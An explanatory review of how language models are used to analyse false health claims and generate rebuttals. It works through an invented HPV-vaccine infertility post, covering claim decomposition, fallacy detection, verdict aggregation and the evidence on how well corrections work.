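# Generating tailored rebuttals to health misinformation with language models, and the risk that the same methods spread it

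## What a rebuttal system does, and the terms needed to judge one

A rebuttal is a reply that rejects a claim and gives the reasons. Researchers also call it a counter-argument, counterspeech or debunking. In the 2020s they began to use language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write rebuttals of false health claims and tailor each one to the person who believes the claim. A rebuttal system includes the model and the steps around it, from analysing the claim to testing the reply on readers. The same software can also generate arguments for false claims, so researchers study both how well the rebuttals work and how much the method could help people who spread falsehoods.

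### Misinformation, disinformation and honest dispute

Researchers have no single definition of misinformation. The US National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025) cites a review that found 75 definitions of misinformation and related terms in health research alone. The report's own definition covers information that states or implies a claim conflicting with the weight of accepted scientific evidence at the time.

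Because this definition covers what a text implies, a text can be misinformation without containing a false sentence, and a system that only checks sentences for falsehood would miss it. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), gives an example. In 2021 the *Chicago Tribune* accurately reported in a headline that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination and that US health authorities were investigating his death. The headline suggested that the vaccine killed him, although nobody had evidence that it did, and the article became the most shared story on Facebook in the first quarter of that year.

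Disinformation is false or misleading information that someone creates or shares in order to deceive. Because intent is hard to prove, both of these expert groups leave it out of their definitions of misinformation. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, add that people who pass a post on may have different motives from the person who wrote it. The same post can be disinformation when its author publishes it and misinformation when a worried parent forwards it, but the evidence against its claim is the same in both cases.

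Honest scientific dispute is harder to separate from misinformation. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the consensus was that the virus spread through surfaces, and it shifted to airborne spread as evidence came in. A definition based on the weight of evidence at the time, if applied strictly, would have counted some early proponents of airborne spread as misinformed. The National Academies committee concedes that the bodies that establish consensus can be biased, and that dissenters who lack their resources risk being accused of spreading misinformation. Baydili and colleagues would separate scientific uncertainty, legitimate disagreement among experts and unconfirmed claims from claims that evidence has directly shown to be false. A rebuttal system therefore needs a verdict of "unsettled" as well as "true" and "false", and a date on every verdict.

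### The example: a post about the HPV vaccine

A post might read, "A US study shows girls given the HPV vaccine can't have children; it was rushed out for profit." HPV, the human papillomavirus, is sexually transmitted and can cause cervical cancer. This post is invented, but Science Integrity Digest's *Concerns about a paper on HPV vaccination and pregnancy rates* (2019) describes a real social media post that made the infertility claim and cited a peer-reviewed paper.

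That paper is *A lowered probability of pregnancy in females in the USA aged 25–29*, which DeLong published in 2018, and it is almost certainly the "US study" in the example. DeLong, who worked in a department of economics and finance, used a national health survey to compare 700 women interviewed between 2007 and 2014. About 35% of the vaccinated women had ever been pregnant, against about 61% of the unvaccinated women. The Journal of Toxicology and Environmental Health, Part A later withdrew the paper. According to its *Retraction*, all the expert reports it received after publication described "serious flaws in the statistical analysis and interpretation". The journal's *Statement of Retraction* (2019) went online on 10 December 2019.

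Much larger bodies of evidence count against the post's claim about infertility. Cochrane's November 2025 review, *What are the benefits and risks of different human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccines*, gathered 225 studies of HPV vaccination covering more than 132 million people. It found moderate-certainty evidence that the vaccine probably does not raise the risk of infertility. The claim is therefore misinformation by either of the expert definitions.

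### Why people turned to language models

False health claims outnumber the people qualified to answer them. The Duke Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide on 1 June 2026, down from 464 in 2024. Of the 141 organisations that answered the survey for the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 61.7% had ten or fewer full-time employees and 38.3% had cut staff during 2025. The share that checked claims about public health fell from 95.6% to 86.1% in a year.

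Doctors report seeing more patients influenced by misinformation. The Physicians Foundation, a US nonprofit, polled over 1,000 physicians in March 2026 (Fierce Healthcare, *Docs are seeing more patients influenced by mis- and disinformation*), and 69% said they met such patients at least moderately often, up from 61% a year earlier (Medical Economics, 2026). These are doctors' impressions, and they may partly reflect growing attention to the subject.

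Ordinary users write most of the corrections on social media, but their replies are often poor. *Reinforcement Learning-based Counter-Misinformation Response Generation* (He, Ahamad and Kumar, 2023) cites earlier research on Twitter in which ordinary users wrote 96% of the replies that countered misinformation. Professional fact-checkers could verify only a handful of stories, usually after the stories had gone viral. In the paper's own sample of 754 replies disputing tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, 38% were rude and 76% offered no evidence.

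A language model can answer cheaply, within seconds and at any hour. Nan (2026), in *Generative AI and health misinformation*, sees the most promise in using models where human experts cannot keep up with the volume of misinformation in real time, as a supplement to the experts' work. This argument from volume is stronger than the evidence that models write better replies than people. Dhanuka, Poddar and Ghosh (2025), in *Utilising Large Language Models for Generating Effective Counter Arguments to Anti-Vaccine Tweets*, compared model and human replies to 40 tweets and judged the models' replies more complete and consistent. But experts were too expensive to hire, so two people with average knowledge of the field wrote the human replies.

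### How the systems work

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. It writes by making that prediction over and over. The basic procedure does not check whether the result is true, so a model can produce a fluent, confident sentence that is false, or cite a study that does not exist.

A prompt is the text that a user or developer gives the model. One prompt in Dhanuka and colleagues is "Generate a strong counter-argument for the tweet", followed by the tweet. A longer version also lists the concerns to discuss, such as side effects or the profits of drug companies. Changing the prompt changes the output without changing the model.

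Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on a smaller set of examples of the work it should do. Dhanuka and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write replies to about 2,000 anti-vaccine tweets, then used the tweet-reply pairs to fine-tune smaller models that are cheaper to run. A model trained this way can pick up the errors in its examples along with their style.

In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches for documents relevant to the question and puts passages from them into the prompt, so that the model doesn't rely only on what it learned in training. *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Evidence-Based Counterspeech Against Health Misinformation* (Anik, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches both the live web and a fixed library, which includes material from bodies such as the World Health Organization. The web search adds current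 information as the library goes out of date, but it also brings in less reliable sources. For the HPV post, the model could write from the Cochrane review or from the retracted paper, depending on which documents the system retrieves.

A complete process has eight stages:

1. Take the claim apart into sub-claims, statements that someone can check one at a time.
2. Choose the form of the correction, which researchers judge by its correction effect (how much less people believe the falsehood than those who saw it uncorrected) and its persistence effect (how much more they still believe it than those who never saw it).
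3. Fetch evidence that bears on each sub-claim.
4. Write the rebuttal from that evidence.
5. Check the draft against the evidence, and correct or discard what fails.
6. Tailor the reply to its reader's stated concern, reading level or personal traits, as *Speaking at the Right Level* (2025) does for people with different levels of health literacy.
7. Test the reply on people, to see what they believe and do afterwards.
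8. Test the method for misuse, for instance with a reversal test, in which the same model argues for a false claim with some people and against it with others.

Published systems tend to cover part of this. Anik and colleagues use a chain of model-based components to retrieve evidence, summarise it, write the reply and polish it. They score the replies for politeness, relevance, informativeness and factual accuracy. A reply could do well on all four without changing what its reader believes.

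### How to read a test on people

Researchers usually run a randomised trial to find out whether a rebuttal changes minds. They assign people to two or more groups by chance, because people who choose to discuss vaccines with a chatbot may already be doubting their beliefs, and those beliefs might have weakened anyway. With random assignment, the groups differ at the start only by chance, and these differences tend to be small when the groups are large. The control group does not receive the treatment being tested. It may get nothing, or a text on an unrelated subject. A strong control gets the best material that already exists, such as an official leaflet.

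Trials use different scales, so researchers often convert their results to an effect size, written *d*. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average:

*d* = (control average − rebuttal average) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose 200 people see the HPV post. Then 100 of them, picked at random, read a rebuttal, and the other 100 read about gardening. All of them then rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly they believe that the vaccine causes infertility. The gardening group averages 60, the rebuttal group averages 54, and the standard deviation is 20, so *d* = (60 − 54) ÷ 20 = 0.3. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.3 means that about 62% of the rebuttal group believe the claim less than the average member of the gardening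 group. With only 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.02 to 0.58.

If the control group read an official leaflet instead of the gardening text and averaged 55, *d* would fall to (55 − 54) ÷ 20 = 0.05, even though the rebuttal is the same. A trial would need roughly 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. An effect size is hard to interpret unless we know what the control group received, because a system that does much better than an unrelated text may do barely better than a leaflet.

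### Belief, intention and behaviour

Trials differ in the outcomes they measure, and this matters as much as what they compare. Belief is what a person takes to be true, for instance that the HPV vaccine causes infertility. Intention is what the person plans to do, such as having a daughter vaccinated. Behaviour is what the person does, which a vaccination record can confirm. Some studies also measure attitudes, such as trust in health authorities.

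In their review of the harm misinformation does, van der Linden and colleagues describe its effects as typically very large on beliefs, considerably smaller on attitudes and small on intentions. In one randomised trial they cite, five social media posts with misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines slightly lowered the number of people in Britain and the United States who said they would "definitely" get vaccinated. Few studies measured real-world behaviour directly. These findings concern misinformation rather than its correction, but they give little reason to assume that a rebuttal that changes what people believe will also change what they do.

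Intention is an unreliable guide to behaviour too. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Association of the HPV vaccination intention‒behavior gap with ehealth literacy*, surveyed students at a Chinese medical university in 2024. Of the 2,884 women who intended to have the HPV vaccine, 41.3% reported at least one dose. The students were volunteers who reported on themselves, and they were surveyed only once, so some of the unvaccinated women may have had the vaccine later. Women from richer households and with better-educated parents were more likely to have followed through, and a rebuttal cannot change either factor. A trial that ends with a belief rating provides evidence about belief, and any broader claim needs further data.

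### The dual-use question

A method has dual use when it serves a harmful purpose as readily as the good one it was made for. Almost every stage of a rebuttal system has a harmful counterpart. A model that can find the concern behind a vaccine post and answer it in the reader's own terms might also be able to find that concern and reinforce it. Baydili and colleagues describe a study in which researchers used a publicly available model to produce 102 disinformation articles about vaccines and e-cigarettes in 65 minutes. In another study, researchers instructed five models to give misleading health answers, and 88 of the 100 answers contained disinformation. Both results show what models can produce under instruction, but not how many readers would believe it. It is not yet settled whether models persuade people of false health claims as well as they persuade them of true ones, or whether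 limits on a model can weaken the first ability without weakening the second.

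## Taking a misleading health claim apart

The example post makes several claims in one sentence: "A US study shows girls given the HPV vaccine can't have children; it was rushed out for profit." Before a system can write a rebuttal, it must identify which of these claims are false and which one matters most. Researchers mainly analyse such posts by splitting them into sub-claims and judging each one, by labelling the concern behind them, or by reconstructing the faulty reasoning that leads from a real study to a false conclusion.

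### Splitting the post into sub-claims

The HPV post contains at least four sub-claims, and they deserve different verdicts.

| Sub-claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A US study linked the HPV vaccine to fewer pregnancies. | True, but the study is unreliable | DeLong's 2018 paper reported the link, and the journal later retracted the paper. |
| The HPV vaccine leaves girls unable to have children. | False | Cochrane's review found that the vaccine probably does not raise the risk of infertility. |
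| The makers rushed the vaccine out. | Unsettled as worded | "Rushed" has no fixed meaning. A checkable version would be that regulators approved the vaccine before its main trials had finished. |
| They did it for profit. | Unsettled as worded | Sales figures can show that a company made money, but not that it cut corners to do so. |

DeLong's own figures also count against the infertility claim, because many of the vaccinated women in the survey had been pregnant.

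A single verdict of "false" on the whole post would hide these differences. It would also give a reader who knows that the study exists a reason to dismiss the reply. A better reply would acknowledge the study, explain that the journal retracted it, and spend most of its length on infertility.

Most systems use a language model to split a claim into sub-claims. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) lists five properties of a good split. Each sub-claim should follow from the original sentence, and evidence should be able to confirm or refute it. It should make sense on its own, so "it was rushed out" has to become "the HPV vaccine was rushed out". Its level of detail should suit the model that checks it. Together, the sub-claims should cover everything checkable in the original.

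### Labelling the concern behind the post

Verdicts on sub-claims do not show what worries the people who share a post. *CAVES* (Poddar et al., 2022) labels about 10,000 tweets opposing COVID-19 vaccines by the specific concerns in each, including side effects, ineffectiveness, politics, drug companies and rushed development. Earlier datasets sorted posts more broadly, into pro-vaccine and anti-vaccine. A tweet in *CAVES* can have several labels, each with an explanation.

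The HPV post would get three of these labels: side effects for "can't have children", rushed for "rushed out", and pharma for "for profit". What a reply needs to do can depend on the label. A parent who fears infertility may want to see the evidence on fertility, while a parent who distrusts drug companies may first want to know who paid for that evidence. Some systems, including the one by Dhanuka and colleagues, therefore put the labels in the prompt used to generate the rebuttal.

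A concern label doesn't show whether a claim is true. The side-effects label covers a sore arm, which vaccines do cause, as well as infertility. The labels also describe the post, and a parent who forwards it may care about only one of the three concerns. The collection covers COVID-19 vaccines, so a system for HPV might need extra labels, such as one for parents who think their daughter is too young for a vaccine against a sexually transmitted virus. In 2022, Poddar and colleagues reported that the best models of the time achieved only moderate scores at assigning the labels automatically.

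### Reconstructing the faulty step

False health claims often cite real studies, and a rebuttal then has to explain why the study does not support the claim. *MISSCI* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) treats such a claim as the conclusion of an argument that starts from an accurate premise, something the study did find. To reach the claim, a reader has to add a false premise that the post leaves unstated. The analyst writes out that false premise and names the fallacy, or type of reasoning error.

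With *P* for the accurate premise, *F* for the false premises and *c* for the claim, the structure is:

*P* ⇏ *c*, but *P* ∪ *F* ⇒ *c*

The arrow means "strongly supports". Glockner and colleagues do not require strict logical proof, because studies of the real world rarely provide it. Showing that one of the necessary premises in *F* is false is enough to rebut the argument for *c*, even if no study has tested *c* directly. However, *c* could still be true for some other reason.

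One of their examples concerns COVID-19 vaccines. A study reported that the virus's spike protein inhibits DNA repair, and people then claimed that the vaccines do too. The unstated premise is that the spike protein from a vaccine behaves like the one from the virus. This is a false equivalence, the fallacy of treating two different things as the same.

The HPV post starts from DeLong's finding that fewer vaccinated women had ever been pregnant. It needs at least three false premises to get from there to "can't have children":

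- **A woman who has never been pregnant is unable to have children.** This is also a false equivalence. Many women in their late twenties have not been pregnant because they use contraception or do not want children yet.
- **Only the vaccine can explain the difference between the groups.** This is causal oversimplification. Nobody assigned the women to vaccination at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways that affect pregnancy.
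- **The pregnancies among vaccinated women do not matter.** This is the fallacy of exclusion, which means leaving out evidence that undermines the conclusion.

A rebuttal based on this analysis can show the reader where the reasoning went wrong, which the verdict "false" does not. However, Glockner and colleagues assume that the cited study is trustworthy, and DeLong's paper was not. A rebuttal that explained only the three fallacies would leave readers thinking that the study was sound, so the system needs to check for a retraction first.

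### How well models find the faulty step

To test models, Glockner and colleagues reconstructed 184 arguments from articles by Health Feedback, a fact-checking organisation that works with scientists. The arguments contained 435 gaps that a false premise had to fill, or about 2.4 per argument. People found the task hard too. On average, a single annotator identified 72.5% of the gaps in the final version.

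GPT-4 correctly named at least one fallacy in 57% of the arguments, compared with 26% for random guessing. When the researchers gave it the false premise, it named the fallacy correctly up to 77% of the time. Much of the difficulty was therefore in finding the unstated premise.

This test was easier than real fact-checking in one respect, because the models read short summaries of each study, based on articles that fact-checkers had written to explain the error. In *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence*, Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024) linked the summaries to passages from the studies themselves, creating a follow-up dataset called MissciPlus. They then tested whether models could use the misrepresented paper to refute the claim.

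Language models often accepted false health claims when given passages from the scientific papers that the claims misused. Models trained for scientific fact-checking scored between 82% and 91% on their usual test data, but they judged 37–56% of these false claims to be supported. General-purpose models also did worse when given the passages. GPT-4 called 3.6% of the false claims true without evidence and 27.4% with the passages. For Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, the figure rose from 8.3% to 44.4%. The models had probably seen published fact-checks of many of these claims in training, which would not help them with a new claim.

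In preliminary tests, models told to look for fallacies reported them in 85–99% of false claims, but also in 78–99% of true ones. A system that assumes there is a fallacy will nearly always report one, so it first needs a step that checks whether the reasoning is faulty.

These models are now several generations old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. Later work has greatly reduced the resources needed for one part of the task. In *MisSynth*, Poliakov and Shvai (2025) used GPT-5 to generate new examples of fallacies from excerpts of misused papers, then fine-tuned small models on those examples. They measured the results with F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Macro-F1 averages this score over all the categories, so that rare ones count as much as common ones. A perfect score is 1.

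Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 0.334 to 0.711, and the older Llama 2 13B's from 0.218 to 0.681. The best model, Mistral Small 3.2, reached 0.718, above the 0.649 that Glockner and colleagues reported for GPT-4. In an earlier run with another model, Poliakov and Shvai replaced the invented examples with meaningless filler text, and the score fell slightly below that of the untrained model, so the improvement came from the examples' content.

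The test covered only the naming of fallacies, and it gave the models the false premise. To rebut a new post, a model would have to find that premise itself. The gains were also uneven. Llama 2 13B became worse at recognising false equivalence, the error in both the spike-protein claim and the HPV post, falling from 0.614 to 0.479. No health professional reviewed the invented examples.

The reasoning behind a verdict is still harder to get right than the verdict itself. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) compares how people and language models reason about claims that misuse scientific studies, and reports that a model's share of correct verdicts substantially overstates the quality of its reasoning. A model can reject the HPV post for a bad reason, and that reason would then appear in the rebuttal, which has to explain the verdict.

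### When splitting improves the verdict

Splitting a claim into parts makes a verdict easier to inspect, because a reader can see which part failed. It does not always make the verdict more accurate, and earlier studies disagreed about whether it helps. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tested two possible explanations for this disagreement, which were whether each sub-claim has its own evidence and whether the verdicts on the sub-claims are reliable. They split 399 complex claims from tweets about five breaking news events into 1,169 sub-claims. Annotators judged each sub-claim and marked the sentences in news articles that supported or contradicted it. A language model, Qwen3-14B, then judged the whole claims.

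The model scored a macro-F1 of 0.564 when given each whole claim with all its evidence. Splitting the claims raised this to 0.627 when each sub-claim came with its own evidence and the annotators' verdict. When the researchers instead repeated all the evidence after every sub-claim, the score was 0.587, a gain too small to distinguish clearly from chance. Matched evidence without the verdicts gave 0.549, slightly worse than not splitting. With repeated evidence and the model's own, less reliable verdicts, the score fell to 0.434.

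The researchers also tried splitting on COVID-Fact, which contains claims about COVID-19, and on MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects. Neither dataset had evidence matched to sub-claims, so the researchers could test only repeated evidence, without verdicts on the sub-claims. The score fell by 0.011 on COVID-Fact, which could be chance, and by 0.067 on MMM-Fact. The study's clear gain from splitting came from news events and relied on human annotation that a working system would have to replace.

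The kind of mistake also mattered, because a missing verdict did less damage than a wrong one. Qwen3-14B judged sub-claims better than a smaller specialised model, with a macro-F1 of 0.569 against 0.458. But when each sub-claim had its own evidence, the two models' verdicts led to similar scores on the whole claims, 0.596 and 0.584. The smaller model was more cautious, answering "unverified" for 35% of sub-claims, compared with 16% for Qwen3-14B. This caution also meant that it caught only 4% of the false sub-claims, while Qwen3-14B caught 31%. A rebuttal system that abstained that often would miss many claims like the one about infertility.

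Tran, Mai and Le (2026), in *CREDENCE*, tested a system that splits a claim, checks the split against fixed rules and repairs it. They report better results than from judging the whole claim or from using the splitting method of an older system called FActScore. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Dataset | Whole claim | CREDENCE split | FActScore split |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (claims about Wikipedia facts) | 89.8 | 90.0 | 80.9 |
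| PubHealth (public health) | 68.8 | 69.9 | 68.6 |
| CovidFact (COVID-19) | 69.1 | 71.2 | 49.4 |
| LIAR-PLUS (political statements) | 51.1 | 67.0 | 58.3 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 54.1 | 79.9 | 75.4 |

The gains range from 0.2 percentage points on FEVER, where most claims already state a single fact, to 25.8 on SciFact. They are only 1.1 and 2.1 points on the two datasets closest to the HPV post. Tran and colleagues also removed the PubHealth claims that fact-checkers had labelled "unproven" or "mixture". These claims made up about 44% of the test set, and separate verdicts ought to be most useful for them.

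The 25.8-point gain on SciFact is less impressive than it looks. Of the 188 claims, 124 were false, so a system that always answered "refuted" would have been right 66% of the time, which is better than judging whole claims did. Tran and colleagues describe a rule that refutes the whole claim if any sub-claim fails, and this rule by itself pushes verdicts towards "refuted", the more common answer. Some of the gain may therefore come from the rule instead of the splitting.

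The FActScore column shows that a poor split can lower the score on CovidFact by almost 20 points. One likely reason is that FActScore produces too many pieces. Magomere and colleagues found that it broke chatbot answers into about 23 sub-claims on average, with a macro-F1 of 65.5%. Their own system produced about eight and scored 71.8%. A system that produced fewer than two on average scored about 66%.

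Extra pieces can also distract a model. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) reports that, in tests on numerical claims, splitting a claim into yes/no questions made the verdicts less accurate, mainly because some questions concerned details that were not central to the claim and the model's reasoning shifted to them. For the HPV post, asking which US survey DeLong used would be this kind of distraction. The system would do better to match Cochrane's findings to the infertility sub-claim and the retraction notice to the sub-claim about the study.

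### Combining the verdicts

A system that judges sub-claims separately still has to combine the results, and errors add up quickly. Suppose that a true claim has four sub-claims, and that a model judges each one correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all four verdicts are right is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656, or about 66%

If a model judges each sub-claim correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of judging all of them correctly is 43% with eight sub-claims and 9% with 23. To get four sub-claims all right 90% of the time, it would need to be about 97.4% reliable on each. In practice the errors are rarely independent, because the same model often judges every sub-claim from overlapping evidence. At 90% reliability on each, the chance of four correct verdicts is 90% if the errors always occur together and 60% if they never do.

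The effect of a mistake on the final verdict depends on the rule for combining the verdicts on sub-claims. Magomere and colleagues accept a sentence only if the evidence supports all of its sub-claims. Under that rule, wrongly rejecting one sub-claim is enough to reject a true claim, so the system in this example would wrongly reject 34% of true claims.

Majority voting tolerates single mistakes, but it fails on exactly the kind of claim that misuses a study. Suppose that a system splits the argument in the HPV post as follows:

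1. A US study compared pregnancies among vaccinated and unvaccinated women. (True)
2. Fewer of the vaccinated women had been pregnant. (True)
3. The vaccine caused the difference by making women infertile. (False)

If every verdict is correct, the system accepts the argument by two votes to one, even though the argument depends entirely on the false causal link. More accurate verdicts make this error more likely. If each verdict is 90% reliable, majority voting rejects the argument only 17% of the time, nearly always because the system has misjudged one of the true statements. A rule that rejects the argument when any sub-claim is judged false rejects it 92% of the time.

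Tran and colleagues illustrate the problem with two versions of a claim about a gene variant and nerve cells. The versions differ in one verb, "delaying" or "causing", and only one of them is true. Splitting the false version gives two supported sub-claims and one refuted one, so the system catches the error only if one refuted sub-claim is enough to reject the whole claim. The paper is inconsistent about this rule, describing it as a majority vote in one place and explicitly ruling out majority voting in another.

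Rejecting a claim because any part of it is false can be too strict, as an example from Akhter and colleagues shows. A tweet reported that a Germanwings jet carrying 148 people had crashed in southern France on its way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. The jet was carrying 150 people, so one of the tweet's four sub-claims was false. The dataset still labels the tweet as true, because it got the crash itself right and the number was a minor error in an early report.

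Counting true and false parts cannot handle both cases. The system has to identify the sub-claim that the whole claim depends on, ideally before it has the verdicts, and give that sub-claim the most weight. In the HPV post, it is the sub-claim about infertility.

### How to notice a bad split

A practitioner can catch many errors in how a post was split into sub-claims by reading the sub-claims without the post. If all of them could be true while the post was still misleading, the split has left out part of the post's message.

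Attribution, meaning who said or found something, is easy to lose. Tran and colleagues discuss a claim that a Facebook post says a series of 11 photos comes from the 1918 flu pandemic. The FActScore method weakened the reference to the Facebook post, which changed what a checker would look for. If a system drops "a US study shows" from the HPV post, it may never look for the study or discover its retraction. The opposite mistake is to keep the attribution in every sub-claim. "A US study linked the vaccine to infertility" could be rated "true" just because someone published such a study, without anyone checking whether the vaccine causes infertility.

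Causal links disappear when a system splits sentences at words such as "because". Tran and colleagues prompted a model to turn "A because B" into A and B. Split this way, "fewer of these women had been pregnant because they had the HPV vaccine" becomes "fewer of these women had been pregnant" and "they had the HPV vaccine". Both statements are true of the vaccinated women in DeLong's survey, so no rule for combining the verdicts could reject the claim. A careful split adds the causal link as a separate sub-claim, "the vaccine caused the difference". Magomere and colleagues guard against losing such links by having their model list relationships such as cause, time and attribution before splitting.

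Even a careful split can fail to expose some misleading claims, because each sub-claim may be true. Every statement in the 2021 headline about the doctor who died after a COVID-19 vaccination, for example, was true. Researchers call it paltering when someone deliberately misleads with true statements. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the research it covers that guarantees a split will preserve the truth of the original claim, and adds that even a split that preserved it might lose what the claim implies. One remedy is to return to the whole claim at the end. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) proposes keeping the sub-claims for structure but accepting evidence only if it supports the full claim. If a claim misleads by implication, someone also has to write out the implied statement, such as "the vaccine killed the doctor", as a sub-claim.

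Splitting a claim can also turn an opinion or a value into a factual sub-claim. "For profit" may express the view that companies should not make money from children's health, which no trial can prove or disprove. If the system has to answer "true" or "false", it will give a verdict without a basis, and the reader will get facts about vaccine safety in reply to a moral objection. Practitioners can catch this by asking what evidence would change the verdict. If they cannot name any, the statement either needs a definition, as "rushed" does, or does not belong in the list of facts to check.

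## Choosing the form of the correction

Once a system has picked out the most important sub-claim, its designer has to decide whether the reply should repeat the false claim, whether it should explain the error at length or just deny the claim in a line, and whether it should name a health authority or a chatbot as its source. Psychologists have tested these choices in experiments, mostly with corrections that people wrote. The results can help the designer write the prompt. They also show how effective ordinary corrections are, and a model's rebuttal should be at least as effective.

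### What a correction removes and what it leaves

Suppose that researchers divide people at random into three groups. One group sees the HPV post alone, another sees the post and then a correction, and a control group sees neither. Everyone then rates their belief in the infertility claim from 0 to 100. The correction effect (what the correction removed) and the persistence effect (what it left) are both effect sizes:

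correction effect = (post alone − post with correction) ÷ standard deviation

persistence effect = (post with correction − neither) ÷ standard deviation

If the averages are 60 for the post alone, 50 for the post with a correction and 45 for neither, and the standard deviation is 25, then:

correction effect = (60 − 50) ÷ 25 = 0.4

persistence effect = (50 − 45) ÷ 25 = 0.2

The post raised belief by 15 points, and the correction removed 10 of them. Psychologists regularly find that a falsehood still influences people after it has been corrected, which they call the continued influence effect. According to van der Linden and colleagues, this may happen because people either do not fully work the correction into their understanding of the subject or fail to recall it when they need it.

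### The dispute over a pooled average

In a 2023 meta-analysis, the psychologists Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín averaged the results of earlier studies on correcting misinformation about science. They concluded that attempts to debunk it "were, on average, not successful". The average effect was *d* = 0.19, which fell to 0.11 after they corrected errors in their data. The 95% confidence interval for the corrected figure, −0.04 to 0.26, includes zero.

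To get this average, Chan and Albarracín gave each persistence effect a minus sign and averaged it with the correction effects. In the HPV example, that gives (0.4 − 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.1, which is almost the published figure, even though the correction removed two-thirds of the damage. The next table keeps the other averages at 60 and 45 and changes only the result of the correction.

| Average belief after correction | Share of damage removed | Correction effect | Persistence effect | Pooled figure |
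|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | None | 0 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| 54 | 40% | 0.24 | 0.36 | −0.06 |
| 52.5 | Half | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 50 | Two-thirds | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 45 | All | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |

A pooled figure of zero therefore means that corrections remove about half of the damage, and a perfect correction would score only 0.3 in this example. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) made this objection in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, attributing the null result to the pooling of two distinct effects. The behavioural scientist Joe Simmons compared the method to judging a diet by averaging the pounds lost with the pounds not lost. Someone who wanted to lose 10 pounds and lost 5 would score zero despite having made progress. In *Meaningless Means #4*, Simmons (2025) separated the two effects in the corrected data and got 0.48 for correction and 0.39 for persistence. He advised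 against citing even these averages, because the underlying studies differ so much and some of their results may be invalid.

Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defended the pooling. Only 28% of the experiments measured both effects, so analysing either one alone would have meant discarding many results. They were also more interested in which conditions make corrections work better than in the overall average. Their most important argument concerns publication bias, the tendency to publish some results and not others. The pattern of published results suggested that studies of correction were missing some failures, while studies of persistence were missing cases where little of the falsehood's influence remained, so pooling the two gave a more balanced set of results.

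Butler and colleagues are right that the pooled figure does not show that corrections fail. Under Chan and Albarracín's reading, in which a negative value signals backfire, a correction that lowered belief from 60 to 54 would count as harmful. Nor is the average easier to interpret because two biases roughly cancel. But the reply gives a good reason to think that published correction effects are too large, and it rightly points out that a correction effect reported alone does not show how much belief in the falsehood remains. The pooled result also depends on how the effects are averaged. Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reproduced the main finding but got a statistically significant effect with other averaging methods.

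The two sides also disagree about how later papers used the original article. Butler and colleagues judged that 18 of 52 later papers cited it as evidence that correcting science misinformation does little or nothing. Chan and Albarracín reviewed the same papers and agreed on only six. A system designer who reads that "debunking doesn't work" should check whether the claim is based on the article's average.

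### How much to expect, and for how long

Chan and Albarracín estimated the correction effect on its own at *d* = 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50), or about 10 points on the 100-point scale in the example. A 2021 meta-analysis of corrections of health misinformation on social media, covering 6,086 people, found almost the same effect, 0.40 (interval 0.25 to 0.55), but could not rule out publication bias. In its data, corrections worked better when experts made them and when the topic mattered to the participants.

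An effect of about 0.4 is a reasonable, perhaps optimistic, expectation for a written correction that people read once. Conversations with chatbots need separate trials. The 0.4 figure comes mostly from comparisons with no correction, so a model whose rebuttals scored 0.4 against the uncorrected HPV post would only match an average correction.

The effect of a correction shrinks with time. In one experiment in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, corrections accounted for 49% of the otherwise unexplained variation in people's reliance on a falsehood when they answered immediately, and 7% after a delay. The falsehood's influence also fell, from 43% to 15%, so people were forgetting both the falsehood and the correction. Van der Linden and colleagues cite a study in which corrections still had some effect after up to two years, but they recommend repeating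 corrections because people forget them, or forget that the source was credible.

Corrections can also work on falsehoods that a model wrote. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports an experiment in which people relied on AI-generated misinformation about as much as on human-written misinformation, and a correction afterwards reduced that reliance. A warning beforehand that discredited the source had no clear effect.

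### Whether corrections backfire

A correction backfires if it leaves people more convinced of the falsehood, or less willing to act on good advice, than they would have been without it. Researchers have proposed two main reasons this might happen. People tend to believe familiar claims, so a correction that repeats the myth might strengthen it. A correction might also threaten a belief that is part of someone's identity and make that person defend it harder.

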